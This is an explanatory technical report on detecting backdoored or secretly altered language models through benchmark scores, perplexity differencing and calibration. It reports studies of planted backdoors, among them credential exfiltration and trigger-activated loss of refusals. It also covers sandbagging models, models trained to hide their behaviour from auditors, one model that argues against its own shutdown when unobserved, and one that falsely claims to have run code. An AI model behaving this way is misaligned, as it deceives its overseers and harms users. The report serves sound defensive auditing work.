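Hughes, Xing and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* (2026), mainly to test methods for finding triggers. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "pls". Others turn negative about everything, or only about one named person. The researchers also concluded that TruthfulQA scores can flag tampering. Pallakonda and colleagues built software assistants that behave normally until the system date reaches 2026, when they also start uploading the user's credentials to an outside server. The team compared these models with clean controls on TruthfulQA and three other tests of safety and bias, and concluded that comparing benchmark scores does not detect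 tampering.

| | Hughes and colleagues | Pallakonda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Six, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, from four families | Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on |
| Planted behaviour | Ending refusals, calling harmful prompts safe, negative sentiment, hostility to one person | A hidden upload of credentials |
| Poisoned share of training data | 1% to 10% | 50% |
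| Clean control | Same data without the poisoned examples, for every configuration | Same data without the poisoned examples, for each model size |
| Training seeds for the control | Not stated | One |
| TruthfulQA, backdoored against control | Up to 10% | +0.3 points at 8B, −3.5 at 4B |
| Other tests | Within about 2.5% | Up to 7.7 points on the other safety and bias tests |

In the first study, the direction of the shift in TruthfulQA scores depended on the planted behaviour. Models that stopped refusing scored lower than their controls, while models trained to be negative scored higher. Scores on the other three tests, which cover science questions and common sense, changed by at most about 2.5%.

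Both studies used clean fine-tunes for comparison, so a wrong choice of comparison model does not explain their disagreement. That choice can still make a large difference. In the second study, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 67.0% on TruthfulQA, the clean control 55.3% and the backdoored model 55.6%. An examiner with only the base model for comparison would have measured a drop of 11.4 points, larger than anything in the first study, and almost all of it came from harmless training.

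The difference in TruthfulQA shifts more likely comes from the kind of behaviour planted. Training a model to comply with harmful requests or write hostile text could affect how readily it repeats or rejects a popular myth. The credential backdoor only adds a command to an otherwise normal reply, so training it in should have little effect on trivia answers. The amount of poison alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because it was far larger in the second study, where TruthfulQA shifted less.

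In the first study, some of the backdoored behaviour also appeared without the trigger. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 23% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45%. An ordinary benchmark can detect generally weaker refusals like these. But this cannot fully explain the changes in benchmark scores, because the sentiment backdoors rarely activated without the trigger and TruthfulQA scores still changed.

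Kaplan found that letting a model reason before answering could hide a shift of 30 points. The second study ran all its models with reasoning on, which may also have affected its results. Nobody has tested whether reasoning hides shifts on TruthfulQA too. Researchers could do so by planting both kinds of backdoor in the same base model and running TruthfulQA with reasoning on and off.

The second study's greatest weakness is that it had only one control per model size. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one control, they couldn't separate the 7.7-point gap on BBQ, a test of social bias, from random variation between training runs. Their scores for all 18 benchmarks show that the problem extends beyond that gap. The table gives a selection of these scores, in percent.

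| Size and benchmark | Base | Clean control | Backdoored | Backdoored minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, average of 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | +0.6 |
| 4B, HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | −10.7 |
| 4B, MMLU (knowledge) | 69.7 | 68.0 | 61.7 | −6.3 |
| 4B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 | +18.9 |
| 8B, average of 18 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 | −0.6 |
| 8B, HellaSwag | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 | −4.7 |
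| 8B, BBQ | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 | −7.7 |

The averages nearly match, but individual scores are far apart. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, so a difference of 10.7 points is about 16 standard errors. The choice of questions cannot explain a difference that large, but random differences between training runs might. On the programming test, the clean control had the unusual result, losing 23 points from the base while the backdoored model lost 4. The backdoored model also trained for twice as many steps, because the poisoned examples doubled its dataset. The two further backdoored versions at each size had similar scores, but both started from the first one's weights, so they are not independent repetitions.

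Pallakonda and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the attack leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. Their backdoored models differed from the controls, and a comparison with a single control can't show whether the backdoor caused the difference.

### How large a shift has to be

Sampling noise limits how small a shift TruthfulQA can detect. At an accuracy near one half, a score from its 817 questions has a standard error of 1.75 points, and an unpaired difference between two models has a standard error of 2.5 points. A 10-point shift is four standard errors, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally good, but a 2.5-point shift is only one standard error and is weak evidence of a change. Pairing the results by question helps only slightly. If exactly one model is right on a fifth of the questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and a 2.5-point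 shift is still only 1.6 standard errors.

The same arithmetic weakens the negative result. If Pallakonda and colleagues used all 817 questions, the 95% interval around their 0.3-point difference runs from about −4.5 to 5.1 points, which rules out a 10-point effect in that pair of models but not a 4-point one.

An examiner who checks many benchmarks and reports the largest shift needs a higher threshold. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of comparisons. With four benchmarks and an overall rate of 5%, each benchmark gets 1.25%, which raises the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 standard errors, or from 4.8 to 6.2 points on TruthfulQA. With 18 benchmarks, the threshold rises to 7.4 points, which a 10-point shift in a single suspect model would still easily exceed.

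The 10% in the first study is harder to judge because it is the largest result from many models. If it means percentage points, and the researchers compared 24 combinations of model and backdoor on four benchmarks, there were 96 comparisons and the threshold is 8.6 points. If they tested all 800 models, there were 3,200 comparisons and the threshold is 10.7 points, slightly more than the shift they found. Their better evidence is that the average shift went down for one kind of backdoor and up for two others, which is hard to produce by picking out one extreme model.

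None of these thresholds accounts for variation between training runs. Suppose that clean fine-tunes with different seeds vary on TruthfulQA with a standard deviation of 3 points. This is modest, since the three OLMo runs described earlier had a spread of more than 7 points. The standard error of a difference between one suspect and one control then rises from 2.5 to 4.9 points, so the 10-point shift is only two standard errors and no longer passes the test for four benchmarks. Averaging several controls removes most of their share of this noise, but the suspect's share remains because it is a single training run.

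Testing all the benchmark changes together can detect a change that no single benchmark reveals. One such test squares the standardised changes and adds them up, so that gains and losses can't cancel. For example, changes of 1.5, −1.8, 1.6 and 2.0 standard errors on four benchmarks are each too small to reach the corrected threshold of 2.5, but their squares add up to 12.1. If the benchmarks are independent, noise alone produces a sum above 9.5 only one time in twenty.

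Benchmark scores are rarely independent, because fine-tuning that harms performance on one reasoning test often harms it on another. Testing the scores jointly would require the examiner to measure how the scores of clean models vary together, which takes at least 19 controls for 18 benchmarks. Pallakonda and colleagues did not try such a test and doubt that it would help against their backdoor. The BBQ gap was no larger than shifts that clean training had caused elsewhere, and the backdoored models mostly scored better than the controls on XSTest, a safety test, although damage from poisoning should have lowered their scores.

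### Side effects that better training removes

Researchers usually test detection methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. If the training was crude, the organism may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to that behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published organisms built from a small Gemma model, each with a secret rule for making a decision. On MT-Bench, in which a language model grades chat replies, the organisms kept 85.7% of the base model's score. A judge could also easily recognise their written reasoning.

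Wang and colleagues then retrained organisms with the same secret rules using DPO instead of example answers. This restored much of the lost chat quality, along with general knowledge and natural-looking reasoning. They found a similar difference in a new set of medical models with planted demographic biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Among models that had learned the bias adequately, those trained by DPO kept clearly more of their medical accuracy. A detector that succeeds on the original organisms might therefore fail on better-made ones, and its published detection rate would then overstate how well it catches a careful attacker.

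Deliberate changes to safety behaviour have equally uneven side effects. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) found that the effect of removing refusals on grade-school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the tool.

### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Benchmarks average over ordinary questions, and a backdoor acts only when its trigger is present. If a share $\pi$ of the test questions contains the trigger, and the planting had no side effects, the change in the score is

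$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \pi\,(a_{\text{trigger}} - a_{\text{normal}})$$

where $a_{\text{trigger}}$ is the model's accuracy on questions with the trigger and $a_{\text{normal}}$ its accuracy on the same questions without it. Say that one question in a thousand contains the trigger, and that the model always gets it wrong where it would normally be right 80% of the time. The score falls by 0.08 points, far below what any test in this section could detect. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, no question will contain it and the score won't change at all, however harmful the behaviour is.

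Experiments have found that a model with a hidden backdoor can score about the same on benchmarks as one without it. One of Khilar's examples is a small model that agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, such models are about 88% accurate, as they were before the change. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes models poisoned during their original training to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Their scores on seven common benchmarks did not differ significantly from those of clean models. The credential backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026. On requests with earlier dates, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model chose the right command 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for its clean control.

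A shift in a benchmark score therefore usually reflects a side effect of the training, not the backdoor itself. A supplier can try to suppress the side effects, but this can weaken the backdoor or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tested training that kept the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the base model's. Negative-sentiment backdoors mostly survived this training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the average success rate of backdoors that end refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. The 8-billion-parameter models lost about half their general ability, which any benchmark would reveal.

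The examiner can make a benchmark more informative by asking the same questions under different conditions. The insurer could repeat its claims questions with several system dates, customer names, languages and sets of available tools, and compare the answers question by question. It doesn't always need the exact trigger to set off a planted behavior. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, the planted trigger was the name Joe Biden, but the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behavior, up to 97% of the time. Varying the conditions would probably not reveal a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase.

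Sampling at a high temperature can also activate a backdoor without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their models 1,000 ordinary requests at a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The backdoored models issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of requests, while the clean controls never issued it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers knew which command to look for because they had planted it. An examiner who didn't know would need a program that recognises suspicious commands in general, and the researchers have not tested the method with one.

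## Comparing perplexity

A benchmark records only whether each answer is right. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, using the probability the model gives to every token, so it can detect changes that never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The simplest test compares the suspect model's perplexity with that of the clean controls on one fixed set of texts.

The texts should come from several domains, some close to the declared training and some far from it. The insurer might collect a few hundred documents each of insurance letters, news, medical advice and shell scripts (files of computer commands), and keep them private so that the supplier can't train on them. Perplexity is an average per token, so it can be compared between two models only if they split text into tokens in the same way. A suspect model and its base normally do, but models from different families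 often don't. For each document, the examiner subtracts one model's average log-probability from the other's, then computes a standard error from the spread of these differences. Each document counts as one observation because its tokens are not independent.

### Why one average says little

Gains in one domain can cancel losses in another. The perplexities in this table are invented.

| Domain | Clean control | Suspect | Change |
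|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance letters | 6.0 | 6.3 | +5% |
| News | 10.0 | 11.0 | +10% |
| Medical advice | 7.0 | 7.56 | +8% |
| Shell scripts | 8.0 | 6.4 | −20% |
| All four, averaged on a log scale | 7.61 | 7.61 | 0% |

The supplier declared training only on insurance documents, but the suspect model has much lower perplexity on shell scripts than a model with only that training. An examiner who looked only at the bottom row would miss this difference and think the models were equivalent. The suspect's training data probably contained commands. They may have come from a harmless batch of general data, but the insurer should ask about them.

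In *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at the research group Arcadia Alignment compared several published model organisms with the models their developers had started from. Most of the organisms still did well on MMLU, but their perplexity on web text was higher. Because the team did not compare them with clean fine-tunes, ordinary forgetting could account for some or all of the rise.

Averaging over a long text can also hide a change. Suppose the control gives one digit of a bank account number in a 1,000-token document a probability of 0.5, and the suspect gives it 0.001. The average negative log-probability rises by $\log(500)/1000$, or 0.006, and the perplexity by 0.6%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the usual kind of language model. If a model can confidently copy a string of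 zeros and ones however long it gets, there is always another string that it copies wrongly, and its perplexity on the two becomes almost the same as they get longer. The paper reports this effect in Gemma 3 4B, with a string of zeros and a string of zeros that ends in a one. An examiner should look at the individual tokens with the largest differences as well as the averages.

Perplexity also mixes up how confident a model is with how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. If it is right on a share $a$ of the questions and gives each answer it chooses a probability of $c$, then

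$$\log \text{PPL} = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

Three made-up models give these results:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| 85% | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.65 |

The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity, 1.65. The model with 90% accuracy has a higher perplexity because it assigns too little probability to the correct answer even when it is right. The model with 85% accuracy is overconfident. When it is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.03, which adds a lot to its average log loss. At that level of confidence, it would need 86.5% accuracy to match the lowest perplexity.

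Perplexity is a much less reliable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, using strings of up to 16 digits, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and score was −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. So if perplexity rises on medical text, the insurer knows the suspect's probabilities changed there, but it still has to test whether the medical answers got worse.

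### Perplexity differencing

A fixed set of texts can reveal a change only if it includes the right domain, and the examiner may have no idea which domain that is. Abu Baker, Baroni and Wilhelm (2026), a small team of independent researchers, get around this by letting the suspect model write the texts. Their method, perplexity differencing, borrows from techniques for extracting memorised training data. It works as follows:

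1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general sources, such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the suspect continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always picking its most likely next token. The opening can stand alone as raw text, or it can be the start of the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the suspect and under a trusted reference model.
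4. Sort the completions by the difference between the two, with the largest first.
5. Read the top 10 or the top 100.

For a completion $y$, the difference is

$$D(y) = \text{PPL}_{\text{reference}}(y) - \text{PPL}_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

The perplexity gap is large when text generated by the suspect model is likely under that model but unlikely under the reference model. A run generates at most a million tokens, and auditors don't have to guess in advance what has been hidden in the model.

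Here is a toy ranking for the insurer's model, with its base as the reference. All the sentences and numbers are invented.

| Completion | Suspect | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before replying, upload the saved passwords to the backup server." | 1.8 | 31.0 | 29.2 |
| "Claims must reach this office within thirty days of the loss." | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| "The committee meets again on Thursday to discuss the budget." | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

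The committee sentence has low perplexity under both models, so it ranks last. The claims sentence ranks higher because the suspect model learned to write such sentences from its declared training. In a real list, dozens of sentences like it could make the one about passwords hard to find. Using a matched clean fine-tune as the reference should lower their rank, since it would have learned to write them too. Abu Baker and colleagues used base models and unrelated models as references, so how much a matched fine-tune would help is an open question.

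The mathematics explains why the top of the list tends to show what training changed. Let $Q$ be the suspect's distribution over completions and $P$ the reference's. If the suspect samples its completions at random, the average gap in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\bigl[\log Q(y) - \log P(y)\bigr] = D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

which is the KL divergence between the models, with the suspect first. Perplexity differencing roughly picks out the completions that contribute most to this total. The match isn't exact, because the method takes the likeliest token at each step instead of sampling, and it subtracts perplexities, not logarithms.

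Independent experimental support also comes from *TuneShift-KD* (Guan, Ohene-Agyei and colleagues, 2026), which used a related gap to copy a fine-tuned model's skill into another model without the original training data. It kept only the prompts where the fine-tuned model assigned low perplexity to its own answer and high perplexity to the base model's answer. Training on the fine-tuned model's answers to those prompts raised Gemma-7B's score on grade-school mathematics from 40.0% to 44.8%, while training on its answers to all the prompts lowered the score to 36.7%. Selecting prompts by this gap evidently captured much of what the fine-tuning had taught.

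### Results on model organisms and AuditBench

Abu Baker and colleagues tried the method on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. These included backdoored models, models with planted false beliefs, and models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For the vast majority of the models, revealing completions appeared near the top of the list. When a backdoor's output was a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even though nobody had supplied the trigger. For the broadly harmful models, the list also included kinds of bad behaviour that were absent from the training data.

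These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work for an examiner, because the researchers counted revealing completions under whichever setup worked best for each model. The setups differed in the source of the openings and in whether they used the chat template. An examiner can't know the best setup beforehand and would have to read several lists, as the researchers advise.

A harder test is whether the list helps someone who doesn't know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a public set of 56 models for this purpose, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4,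 whose role all the models play. Every model was then trained not to confess. Before that step, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests and the conversation-trained ones in about 9%. The stronger of the two methods used to train against confessing reduced both rates to 2% or less.

In the AuditBench test, an AI agent investigates a model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried raised this to 58.0%. It uses another model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to complete. In a comment on *your model organisms might be fried*, the developers of perplexity differencing reported an average detection rate of 0.73 for an agent that could read the top of the list their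 method produces.

That is a large improvement, but it came mostly on the easier models. The developers say that the method nearly saturates the benchmark on the document-trained half. If it succeeded on every one of those, an overall rate of 0.73 would mean 46% on the conversation-trained half. The conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession are very hard to audit, and no tool in the original study beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 points. And since all 56 models have a hidden behavior, AuditBench can't measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. An agent with ten guesses and a list of odd sentences could easily find something to report in such a model.

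A model with no undisclosed changes can still have odd sentences at the top of its list. When Abu Baker and colleagues compared the published chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base model, many top completions had a Chinese legal or political slant. One opening led the model to warn that something was illegal and contrary to Chinese regulations. The other Qwen models they tested didn't show this. The insurer should run the same ranking on its clean controls before reading the suspect model's list, so that it knows what a normal list looks like.

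An examiner can use the method without knowing the suspect model's base. On AuditBench, most of the improvement remained when the reference was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another family and a tenth of the size. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable, but the ranking apparently still works, probably because almost any other model assigns a low probability to a planted behaviour. When Guan and colleagues used a substitute base, their gain in mathematics shrank from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and their gain in programming hardly changed.

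Someone still has to interpret the list, and they can misread it. In one AuditBench experiment, agents had summaries that plainly described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agents mistook this for a tendency to please the user and missed the actual behaviour.

### What the method missed

Perplexity differencing failed on models trained to sandbag, or hide an ability during tests. The models came from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study in which one team built deceptive models and another tried to catch them. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the most effective ones imitated a weaker model's answers. The builders also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to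 mislead the other team.

The ranking never revealed the sandbagging. For one model, it highlighted the double negatives instead, so an examiner who stopped there would have explained those and missed the sandbagging. This is unsurprising, because a wrong answer to a test question is unlikely to appear in a continuation of three random words, and a weaker model's mistakes look like ordinary text.

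The human investigators did no better at first. Without permission to train the models, they classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three innocent models and missing one of the two sandbagging models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it sometimes improved innocent models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

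The method also failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. None of the model's top 100 completions clearly showed this assumption, and only a few in the top 200 did. A short passage on a random subject rarely calls for any mention of the reader's sex. A model trained to prefer cats was a borderline case. It hardly ever mentioned cats, but under one setup its top-ranked completion described a language model that reflects "the personality and interests of cats".

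Abu Baker and colleagues suggest two extensions, which they have tried only briefly. One is to generate the completions with the reference model and look for those to which the suspect assigns low probability, which could show what the suspect has learned to avoid. For the AuditBench model that favours Russia, this produced several completions mentioning the United States. The other is to change the system prompt so that a known quirk, such as the double negatives, no longer dominates the list.

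### Would a carefully altered model leak?

Perplexity differencing works because fine-tuning tends to make a behaviour more likely everywhere, including where the developers did not intend it. A model fine-tuned on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 becomes more likely to write about PRISM-4 in general. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning also affects internal activations on unrelated text.

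The leak can be large. The Arcadia team tested smaller, document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen, without the system prompt that assigns them the PRISM-4 role. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those stated the model's hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. That is roughly 3% of all completions, or 300 in a run of 10,000, so an examiner would hardly need a ranking to find them.

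A supplier who wanted to hide something would presumably try to prevent this kind of leakage. The developers of perplexity differencing expect that a strategically deceptive model would not leak in this way, and Sheshadri and colleagues likewise caution that their narrowly trained models may be unusually easy to audit. Nobody has yet tested perplexity differencing on models built to avoid leakage, but two studies of such models give some idea of the difficulties it would face.

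Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training to keep each quirk in its proper context. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of responses on average and in at most 1.0%, compared with 0.02% for models without the training. At the average rate, someone reading 100 random responses would have only a 13% chance of seeing the quirk. But 10,000 responses to random openings would contain about 14 examples if the same rate held, and a good ranking might bring several of them into the top 100. Careful training reduced the leakage but didn't eliminate it. The rate was about a hundredth of that in the Qwen models, although the two measurements are rather different.

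More realistic training may affect different tests differently. Szablewski and colleagues found that it often made quirks harder to find in a model's activations. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that one such method showed quirks more clearly in those with better general knowledge. So a well-made alteration is not necessarily harder to detect by every method.

The other study more closely models the supplier the insurer should worry about. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt says that nobody reviews the replies. Given that prompt, one version fails to mention obvious dangers, for example, and another argues against its own shutdown. Each version has a matched control that always behaves well. They tried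 ten ways of provoking the misbehaviour without the trigger, five of which supplied the first words of the model's reply. The altered models and the controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

This shows that a hidden behaviour can go undetected through a fair amount of probing. It doesn't rule out a leak, because each attack produced only 100 completions per model. At the 0.14% rate, 100 completions would seldom contain a leaked example, and the misbehaviour of the controls would hide any that appeared. Ranking 10,000 completions could be more sensitive. Running perplexity differencing on both sets of models and their clean counterparts could settle the matter.

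Kane and colleagues did find a way to tell their altered models from the controls. They trained each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the weights change. With 5% of the weights free, every altered model learned its behaviour faster than its control did. The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, and training with 5% of the trainable weights free brought this behaviour to 64% of the level reached by unrestricted training. The same measure was zero for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at the user, neither of which a large search had found the model doing. The insurer could use this test to follow up a suspicion, such as one raised by the shell scripts, but it would have to guess the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the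 test flags clean models or misses altered ones.

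## Comparing calibration

Unlike perplexity, calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it can detect a change in confidence even when the suspect model and the clean controls give the same answers.

### Measuring the shift

The examiner gives every model the same multiple-choice questions in the same prompt and records the probability of each answer letter. Some probability goes to other tokens, such as the "Sure" with which many chat models begin. For this reason Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, rescale the letters' probabilities so that they add up to one:

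$$\hat p_j = \frac{P(j \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(k \mid x)}$$

If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.54, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, its confidence in A is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60.

The examiner groups answers of similar confidence and plots each group, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A model is overconfident where its points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

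In this invented example, the insurer gives the same 1,000 questions about claims to a clean control model and the suspect model. The two models' answers match on every question, and 700 are correct, but the suspect model's confidence is higher.

| Questions | Accuracy of both | Control's confidence | Suspect's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 63% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
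| 500 | 83% | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The control's ECE is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.022. The suspect's is 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.189. Both models score 70% and get the same questions right, so McNemar's test can't distinguish them.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that higher confidence can close the gap in groups where the model was underconfident, so it doesn't always raise the ECE. If confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in a group with 83% accuracy, the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.03. The examiner should therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which keeps its sign. In the example, this difference is 0.01 for the control and 0.189 for the suspect.

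ECE adds up absolute gaps, so random errors can't cancel and even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero. Such a model would average about 0.019 with groups of these sizes, so the control's 0.022 is not evidence of miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses a paired bootstrap to test a difference in ECE. The method draws a new set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, recomputes both ECEs on it, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval, which doesn't cover variation between training runs.

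An examiner with only text access can estimate a model's confidence by asking each question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Asking the model to state its confidence takes fewer queries but is less reliable. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, even base models had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. The post-trained models also gave higher confidence when an answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's, so the examiner has to use identical wording for every model.

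Reasoning affects calibration too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. When they reasoned, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it.

### The effect of ordinary post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant, and it can change calibration a great deal. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which is one divided by the answer's perplexity.

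| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95, base | The same, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's results for each benchmark don't fit its combined results. For the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE is 0.388 on one benchmark and 0.338 on the other, but 0.262 on the two combined. Accuracy also rises after post-training in the separate benchmark results but falls in the combined results. In both sets of results, the ECE rises several-fold in every model they cover.

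Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in six pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, one of which, Llama-3.1-8B, is also in the table. On MMLU, post-training and the chat template together raised the ECE by an average of 0.158. Without the template, the average increase was 0.131. They counted the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

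The chat template's share of the increase in confident errors after post-training varies from model to model. Llama-3-8B made 18 such errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the template, and 108 after post-training without it. Removing the template therefore removed 85% of the increase, compared with 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral-7B. These counts, from Huang and colleagues, don't support their view that the weights cause most of the increase. An examiner who used a template for one model and not for the other could mistake the template's effect for tampering.

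Answer length also affects measured confidence when confidence is averaged over tokens. One Mistral model fine-tuned on example answers made 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. The number fell because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, whose less predictable wording lowered the average, rather than because it assigned lower probability to the answers themselves. Measuring confidence on multiple-choice letters avoids this problem.

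### Why the training method matters

Base models tend to be calibrated because their training penalises miscalibration. Suppose a model is always 70% confident on yes-or-no questions but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training makes easy improvements like this one, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated.

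DPO has no such brake. For each pair of answers, let $\Delta$ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

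The slope is negative for every value of $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no information about which answer is true. In one family of Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base model and a version fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated.

The insurer's supplier probably used example answers or plain documents, so its training might change the model's ECE very little, though that depends on the data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions. When they used only questions the model could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, much as in the invented example. On questions with unfamiliar answers, accuracy and confidence rose together, and the model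 stayed better calibrated. A matched control therefore needs data about as familiar to the base model as the supplier's data were. Insurance documents full of common knowledge could make a clean model more overconfident than documents full of new policy terms.

### What a shift can establish

A large shift in calibration can reveal undisclosed post-training. Suppose a provider advertises the base version of Mistral-Nemo-12B, but the served model has an ECE of about 0.26 on questions where the real base model scores 0.017. If the prompts and scoring match, the provider is very probably serving a post-trained model. An examiner could reach this conclusion without the weights.

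The developers' own assistants have the shift too, so it doesn't show that the training was hostile. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a model is a raw base model. Xiao and colleagues left the official Llama-3.1-8B out of their experiments partly because it was already decently calibrated in their tests, although they were unsure which training stages it had been through.

### Changes between epochs and seeds

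Knowing a model's training method isn't enough to predict its ECE, which can also depend on how long the model was trained. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO, its ECE was 0.282 after one pass through the data (an epoch), 0.324 after three and 0.410 after ten. If the supplier trained its model for three epochs and the examiner trained a control for one, the two ECEs would differ by 0.042 even if neither model had an undisclosed change.

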